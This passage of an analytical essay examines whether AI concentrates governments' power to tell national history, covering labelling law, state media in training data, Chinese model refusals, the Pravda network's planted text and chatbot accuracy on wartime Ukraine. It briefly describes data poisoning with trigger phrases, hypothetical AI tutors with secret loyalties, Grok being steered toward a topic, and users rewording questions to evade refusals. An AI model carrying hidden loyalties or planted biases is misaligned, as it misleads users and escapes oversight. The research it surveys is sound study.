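| Ban on perfidy in war | Yes, if used to kill, injure or capture | Ordinary deception; lies to civilians | Military and international courts | No known case |
| Platform rules | Usually | Tolerance for official accounts | The company | Yes, but the best-known case did not involve AI |

### One dead soldier in two countries

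Suppose the South Korean Marine Corps made its video of Moon Gwang-uk asleep in his father's arms today, and the German armed forces made an equivalent video of a German soldier. Each uses ordinary commercial software, shows its video at a cemetery and then posts it online without a label.

In Germany, the defence ministry would have a weak case if it argued that the video served a purely military purpose, since the point was to comfort a family and commemorate a death. If that argument failed, the armed forces would be a deployer. At the cemetery, a speaker could tell the guests that AI had made the video, which might be enough for that audience. Online, a stranger could easily mistake the embrace for a real home video, so the clip would need a visible label. Even if the armed forces called the video a work of art, they would still have to disclose the use of AI in some form.

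In South Korea, the Marine Corps would count as a user of AI and not an AI business, so the AI Basic Act would not require it to label anything. The company that supplied the software would have to tell the Marine Corps, its customer, that the output came from AI, but the Act would not require anyone to tell viewers.

German law would require the relatives' consent only for ten years after the soldier's death, so that protection would have expired for a soldier who died in 2010, as Moon did. His family could still object to a serious distortion of his character, but a scene of a son sleeping peacefully would hardly count as one. South Korea's law on defaming the dead would not help either, because the scene, though false, does not damage Moon's reputation.

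The father, however, is alive and appears in the video. He has rights over his own image in both countries, and those rights are probably the family's best legal argument if nobody asked for his consent. The family would not have this argument if he had died before his son.

A German viewer could also complain about the missing label to the Federal Network Agency, which handles complaints under the AI Act. The agency could not fine the armed forces, but it would write to the defence ministry, which supervises them, and normally give the ministry time to reply before acting. A South Korean viewer who complained to the science ministry would probably learn that the Marine Corps had broken no labelling rule.

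## Does AI concentrate the power to tell a nation's story?

The rules on synthetic media mostly deal with one video at a time. A larger worry is that AI will increase governments' narrative power, the ability to decide which account of events most people meet and accept. The argument has four premises:

1. AI removes the cost and labour that used to limit official storytelling.
2. Governments keep assets that their rivals lack, including archives, schools, broadcasters and official authority.
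3. People increasingly ask AI models about the past, and governments can influence the answers.
4. Governments can weaken rival storytellers, such as museums and journalists, at the same time.

The conclusion is about the government's power relative to its rivals, so the first premise can't support it alone. If official and critical films become equally cheap to make, both the government and its critics will make more. The other premises give reasons why the government would gain more than its critics.

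### Cheaper films and fewer objectors

AI has clearly made films cheaper to generate, and not only short memorial videos. *AI-generated Chinese short film goes viral by turning monsters into a story* (Jiang, 2026) describes a 26-minute animation that a creator known as Qingguadan made with several AI tools, including ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.5. The Huaibei project and the Freedom Trucks showed that AI saves much less on research and distribution.

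The need for labour also limited official storytelling, because actors and crew could refuse to take part or could talk to a reporter. AI lets a ministry make a film with a handful of loyal staff. Losing that limit may be the most important part of the first premise, but it is still a projection. Nobody has shown that officials in the documented cases turned to AI because people had refused to do the work.

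### What a ministry has that a critic lacks

Most of a government's advantages in telling the nation's story are much older than AI. The South Korean state, for example, keeps the official records of independence activists. The White House can offer its AI-generated talking founders to schools and embassies. A critic with the same software could make an equally good talking founder, but would have to persuade each school to show it.

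AI may make these assets more valuable. When anyone can generate a convincing picture of a 1940s trench, the picture alone proves little, and viewers have more reason to ask who vouches for it. An archive that holds the original print can vouch for it. A government that controls the archive can open it to friendly producers and close it to others.

But a government's rivals also have evidence. Families keep letters and snapshots, and foreign archives and exiles keep documents that a government would rather see disappear. Nekima Levy Armstrong could answer the White House's altered photograph because she had a video of her own arrest. So the second premise is true of every government to some extent, but much truer of some than others. The Chinese Communist Party controls China's leading media, whereas most American newspapers and broadcasters are private.

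### Do people ask AI about the past?

People use chatbots to learn about politics and history, but it is unclear how many ask about their own country's past. *High-Risk Memories?* points to growing use of AI in history teaching. Chinese-language conversations in a public collection of ChatGPT logs include hundreds of questions that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) says 60 percent of web searches end without a click, and argues that whoever controls the AI summary therefore controls the narrative. That conclusion is too strong, because many of those searches are probably for things like weather forecasts or football scores.

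Governments can influence AI models' answers in at least four ways. State media can enter a model's training data, laws can govern what developers let a model say, a country can build its own model, and propagandists can plant text for models to pick up.

### State media in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In training, a model learns which words tend to follow others. If thousands of pages praise a leader in the same phrases, the model is likely to repeat them when asked about him. State media is well suited to influencing models this way because it is plentiful, repetitive and usually free to read.

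*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this route. It reports six studies, five of them on China. The researchers gathered about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's ideas. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long stretches of wording that matched these articles.

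About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. The keywords included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, so this material covers history as well as current politics. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the official wording had spread to other websites, so a developer who blocked state media would miss it.

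To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an older open model, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted state media articles on the same topics had a weaker effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

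Outsiders can't retrain commercial models in this way, so Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages. A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so state media should affect those answers most. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which question had been asked in Chinese and which in English. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as chance would predict.

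The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the people who speak its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the main ones on current models and found much the same pattern. Across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more pro-government answers, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Newer models also completed phrases typical of state media far more often than the older ones had when given the first half.

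The comparisons between languages can't prove that state media caused the difference. People who live under censorship may write favourably about their government out of caution or belief, and models learn from their text too. That would still be a less direct kind of state influence. The questions were about leaders, institutions and political systems, not historical events. State media covers wars and anniversaries heavily, so a similar bias on those subjects seems likely, but these studies did not measure it.

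### Why the free press is disappearing from the data

Governments may gain influence over models without doing anything new, because independent publishers are withdrawing from open training data. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from this data. They divided the outlets into those with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and those under government control. In English web data, the government-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

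Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI training. They have good reasons, since AI companies have used journalism without paying for it. But each outlet that blocks these programs makes the remaining data less balanced.

The jump to 93 percent is less dramatic than it looks. State media, both independent and controlled, made up only about 0.2 percent of all English pages in 2025. Li and colleagues also applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings had just moved the American government's foreign broadcasters from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises sharply, from 33 to 82 percent.

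Smaller languages are more exposed to state media. State outlets supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur web pages in the data, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian. A government that publishes steadily in a language with few other websites may influence how models describe the speakers' past, and may spend less than it would on films. Other governments, including the American one, have also published in Uyghur, so the Uyghur figure doesn't measure Beijing's influence alone.

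Chatbots also search the web while answering, which gives state media a second way to influence their answers. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 percent of Russian-language answers, 9.8 percent of English ones and 4.0 percent of Latvian ones. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state.

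Li and colleagues tested how media articles affect AI models' answers about territorial disputes, which often involve rival accounts of history. They gave four older models articles before asking which country each of 251 territories belongs to. Articles from one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when they were in English and aimed at foreigners. Combining articles from the media of all the rival claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate. The study measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, which is a reasonable standard but not neutral on every border.

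### Laws about what a model may say

Legal requirements give a government more direct control. In China, generative AI must comply with "socialist core values", and according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung essay, this requirement extends to "important historical matters". A regulator sets the limits in general terms, and the developer must turn them into training examples and filters. A user who asks about a forbidden subject may therefore get a refusal, a change of subject or the official account.

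In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for these limits in ten models from China, the United States and the open-source community. They gave each model the same political request several times, changing only whether it concerned China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. These models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

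Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which often allows criticism but suppresses calls for collective action. A Chinese model might therefore help a citizen write a mildly critical essay about a historical event but refuse to help organise even a patriotic march on its anniversary. Liu and colleagues note that their experiments can't establish whether the law, the training data or the developers' own caution caused the refusals.

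A refusal is harder for outsiders to notice than a deleted post, because only the person who asked sees it. Restrictions can also spread to other countries. When a developer trains a restriction into a model and releases the model for anyone to download, every copy carries it. But Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to trick into answering.

Democratic governments also have some influence over what models produce. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet certain principles, including "historical accuracy". His order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. That complaint was fair, since Google had suspended its Gemini model's pictures of people in 2024 after users found such errors. The order covers only what the government buys, but federal contracts are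 valuable, and a developer might prefer to sell everyone the version that officials like.

### Models built at home

A government can also support its own model. National pride is one reason to do so, as SK Telecom's talk of "AI sovereignty" on Liberation Day suggests. The model's builders choose which archives and newspapers it learns from, and the government can then put it in schools and public offices.

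China's DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how a home-built model can differ. When Messing compared nine current models, it gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers included official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". DeepSeek is a private company subject to Chinese law, so this result may reflect its legal obligations as much as its training data.

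Home-built models can also protect a small country from a larger neighbour's account of history. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian state propaganda out of its model's training data. The developers were especially wary of Russian text on topics where Russian law punishes dissent, because they believed the apparent agreement in such text came from legal suppression rather than real consensus.

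Filtering propaganda out of training data is a sensible precaution, but someone has to decide what counts as propaganda. A less scrupulous government could use the same method to remove its critics' writing and call the result clean data. So far there is little public evidence of a government building a model mainly to teach its version of history, so this risk is still mostly a projection.

### Text written for machines

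Planting text is the most widely discussed route and probably the least reliable. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the articles, and many researchers suspect that they are intended for machines.

For planted text to influence what a model has learned, it has to get through several stages. A crawler must find and copy the page, the developer's filters must let it through, and the model must absorb it strongly enough for it to affect an answer. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) shows how often this can fail:

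- Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, helped by a site directory that makes the pages easy to copy. That is still a tiny part of an archive with billions of pages.
- A Meta model from 2024 could recite most of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had copied the article at least 17 times.
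- The same model could not reproduce text from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- A pro-Chinese network of sites mostly failed because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the crawler saved empty pages.

DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models. It cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents compromised models of various sizes. But those documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing how a model explains a war.

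Studies of chatbots' actual answers have reached very different figures:

- NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).
- Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and found support for false claims in 5 percent of 416 answers.
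- The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models, and about one in six supported or amplified the claims of a sanctioned Russian organisation, InternetUA reported in July 2026.
- Global Disinformation Index found contested or false claims in about 70 percent of answers from two models, using topics with little or no mainstream coverage.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report the largest test, with 6,000 questions, five models and nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from those narratives.

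The choice of questions probably explains much of this range. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots repeat propaganda mainly when asked about a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published very little. Most of the Pravda citations in their study came in reply to narrow questions about details only Pravda had covered. In Greene and Shapiro's test, ordinary questions about Ukraine produced even fewer problems than questions about propaganda.

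The Latvian study also suggests that concern about secret planting is somewhat misplaced. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of citations to hostile-state sources, while most were to openly official Russian media and institutions, often on subjects that other sources covered well.

Data voids still matter for national history because many past events have left little writing in any language. A massacre in a small town may have left one police report and a few memories. If a state archive holds the report and a ministry publishes the only online account of the massacre, a chatbot has little else to use. Nobody has tested how often this happens.

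### What chatbots said about wartime Ukraine

*High-Risk Memories?* comes closest to testing whether AI concentrates the power to tell a nation's story. Makhortykh and two colleagues wrote 74 questions about atrocities against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in Ukraine during the Second World War. They asked Bing Chat, Google Bard and ChatGPT each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 answers with accounts by Western and Ukrainian historians.

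At best, about half of an application's answers in a given language fully agreed with the historians. For Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian, the share was about 30 percent or less. The applications were also more accurate about well-known events than about lesser-known killings. In English, Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70 percent of general questions about the Holocaust correctly, and most answers about the massacre at Babyn Yar were accurate. By contrast, none of ChatGPT's answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians were fully correct.

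More than half of Bard's answers contained invented material, including quotations from nonexistent witnesses. In one answer, Bard falsely stated that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera had personally rejected Nazi ideas and that the Germans arrested him for refusing to fight the Soviet Union. The Kremlin uses Bandera's collaboration with Germany to discredit Ukraine, so this error favored Ukraine's side.

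The study is therefore stronger evidence of unreliability than of state control. The researchers asked each question only once per application and language, and they collected the answers in September 2023, so the results are a poor guide to current chatbots, which are far more capable. The differences between languages may have outlasted the low accuracy, since Messing found that such differences persist in 2026. If so, people in Ukraine and Russia could still be reading different histories from the same chatbot without knowing it.

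### A museum under pressure

The fourth premise concerns the other people who tell a nation's story. Governments have many ways to weaken them, including laws against unapproved portrayals of heroes. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, an organisation that had documented Soviet repression for more than thirty years. The court did not need AI to do this, but the closure makes it harder for historians to fill gaps that people now use chatbots to fill.

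The American government has taken a milder approach. On 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of independence, the White House released a 162-page report (Stoilas, 2026, *White, patriarchal and Christian*) condemning the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Historians reject White House's criticism of Smithsonian museum*, the report accused the museum of "extreme ideological activism" and of failing to tell an "inspiring and unifying" story about the founders' heroism and Christianity's role in the nation's freedom.

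The Organization of American Historians replied that the report presented a partisan attack as historical criticism and was meant to punish the museum. The organization's president, Marc Stein, called it "a declaration of independence from history". Sarah Weicksel, who directs the American Historical Association, answered some of the details. The report claimed that the museum largely ignores the Revolution, but she pointed to objects such as the restored gunboat Philadelphia.

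Weicksel also defended a label about the portraits of George Washington that once hung in many classrooms. The White House had complained that the label did not explain Washington's importance. She replied that most visitors read only a brief label and would never learn anything new if every mention of Washington repeated his biography.

The museum's leaders resisted publicly. Lonnie Bunch, the Smithsonian's secretary, responded to the White House report with a memo (Tsioulcas, 2026, *Smithsonian chief emphasizes 'accuracy and integrity' after White House report*). Anthea Hartig, the museum's director, rejected the description of its leaders as radical activists (WDBO, 2026, *Smithsonian history museum chief rejects White House criticism of its leaders*). Later that month, Trump ordered temporary warning signs outside the museum to direct visitors to the report (Hallas, 2026, *Trump orders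 warnings signs be put in front of Smithsonian*). Bunch's retirement was public by September (Newsroom America), but the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused it.

An elected government may reasonably take an interest in a national museum, especially one that depends heavily on federal money. The problem is that this government also promotes a rival exhibition, the Founders Museum. It offers schools AI portraits that deliver lines written by its allies, while warning visitors about the national museum, which employs historians and displays original objects. This pressure has been observed, but it is not yet clear whether it has changed the museum's exhibits or people's trust in them. AI's only role was to make the rival exhibition easier to produce.

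### When opponents use the same tools

Opponents of governments have also used AI to tell their side, sometimes when they had no other way to speak. In December 2023 Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison, and the country's broadcasters rarely mentioned him. He passed notes to his lawyers, and his party turned them into a script and used voice-cloning software to deliver it in his voice at an online rally. The party disclosed that the voice was AI-generated. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, recorded disruption to social media in Pakistan during the event.

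In February 2024, Khan claimed victory in another speech that used a clone of his voice, after candidates backed by his party won more seats than any other group. Rival parties formed the government, and Khan stayed in prison. AI let him address the public from there, but it did not give him control over internet access or the state.

Venezuelan journalists used AI to hide their identities after the authorities arrested reporters following the disputed presidential election of July 2024. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, launched a news programme with two AI presenters, "El Pana" and "La Chama" (roughly "the mate" and "the girl"). Reporters from about twenty outlets could supply the news without showing their faces. A state broadcaster has little need for this, because its presenters don't risk arrest for reading the news.

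The film that Qingguadan made in China is a subtler case. In it, an ancient historian whose job is to record monsters discovers that they are ordinary people suffering from famine and forced labour. Recording the truth would put them in greater danger, so he protects them by writing that they were monsters, which erases their real story. The film ends with the advice that later generations who read of monsters should "ask about the people".

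By late August 2026 the film had more than 14.5 million views on Bilibili, despite China's strict controls on history. One viewer told Jiang that it raised questions about who has the power to define history and "whose suffering is remembered". Those questions are close to the one at issue here, whether AI concentrates that power.

But the film has no modern setting and names no modern ruler, so viewers have to make any comparison themselves. Jiang's article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which presented the film as a success for AI storytelling. The authorities may have seen no criticism in the film, or may have preferred to praise it. A film about the Great Leap Forward famine would probably have met a different response, even with the same software and an equally good script.

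### Who controls the audience?

Whether cheap production favours the many or the government depends largely on distribution. Suppose a ministry makes ten films a year and shows each to a million pupils, while a critic makes one film that reaches 50,000 people online. The ministry has 10 million viewings and the critic 50,000, a ratio of 200 to 1. More generally, if the state makes *n*ₛ films that each reach *a*ₛ people, and its rival makes *n*ᵣ films that each reach *a*ᵣ people, the ratio is

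(*n*ₛ × *a*ₛ) / (*n*ᵣ × *a*ᵣ).

Cheaper film production does not concentrate power by itself. If AI triples the number of films on both sides and nothing else changes, the ratio is still 200 to 1.

Two things could change the ratio. Some critics made no films before AI, so for them going from none to a few matters more than any multiple. Khan's party, for example, could not have filmed him in prison at any price. But people have limited time, so as more videos appear online, each gets less attention. If the critic's three films reach only 25,000 people each, while pupils still watch what their teachers show them, the ratio rises to 400 to 1.

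The arithmetic doesn't account for luck or talent. One film with 14.5 million views can draw more views than years of official output, which is one reason Chinese state media look for popular videos to promote. The arithmetic also doesn't account for belief, since pupils can watch a film without accepting its message. But it explains why a government that can make people watch its films should gain more from cheap production than one whose citizens choose what to watch. In an open media market, the companies that rank videos and run chatbots may gain more power over the nation's story than the government does.

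### Predictions of extreme concentration

Some scholars expect AI to concentrate much more than the power to tell a nation's story. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and other workers, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do that work, a small group could seize or keep power without these people. The three researchers particularly worry about systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve everyone while favouring whoever built them.

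An actor can refuse to speak a false line, which is a small check on a government's power to tell the nation's story. An AI history tutor secretly loyal to a ruler could bypass that check on a larger scale by giving millions of pupils slightly different answers that all favoured that ruler. Nobody has publicly documented such a tutor. In the nearest observed case, which was cruder, Elon Musk's AI company xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a political topic, South Africa's racial politics. One change was enough to affect Grok's answers, but users soon noticed because it raised the subject in unrelated conversations.

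In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because false content was already plentiful and people's lack of interest limited its reach, so producing more would change little. Their argument applies well to the Pravda network and to flattering videos that nobody shares, but less well to schools, where pupils don't choose the lesson, and to chatbots, which people consult because they want an answer.

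In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI could help a dictatorship gather information and decisions in one place, which human officials could never manage. But he also thinks AI could weaken a dictator's control, which depends partly on fear. If a chatbot repeats a forbidden fact it learned from old text, the government can't intimidate it or punish it as a warning to others.

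Evidence on Chinese models suggests that AI concentrates the power to tell a nation's story, but not completely. The models refuse many requests about Chinese politics, and people in China have no official access to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Yet users can get round some refusals by rewording a question, and the government has to rely on private developers to anticipate what users will ask.
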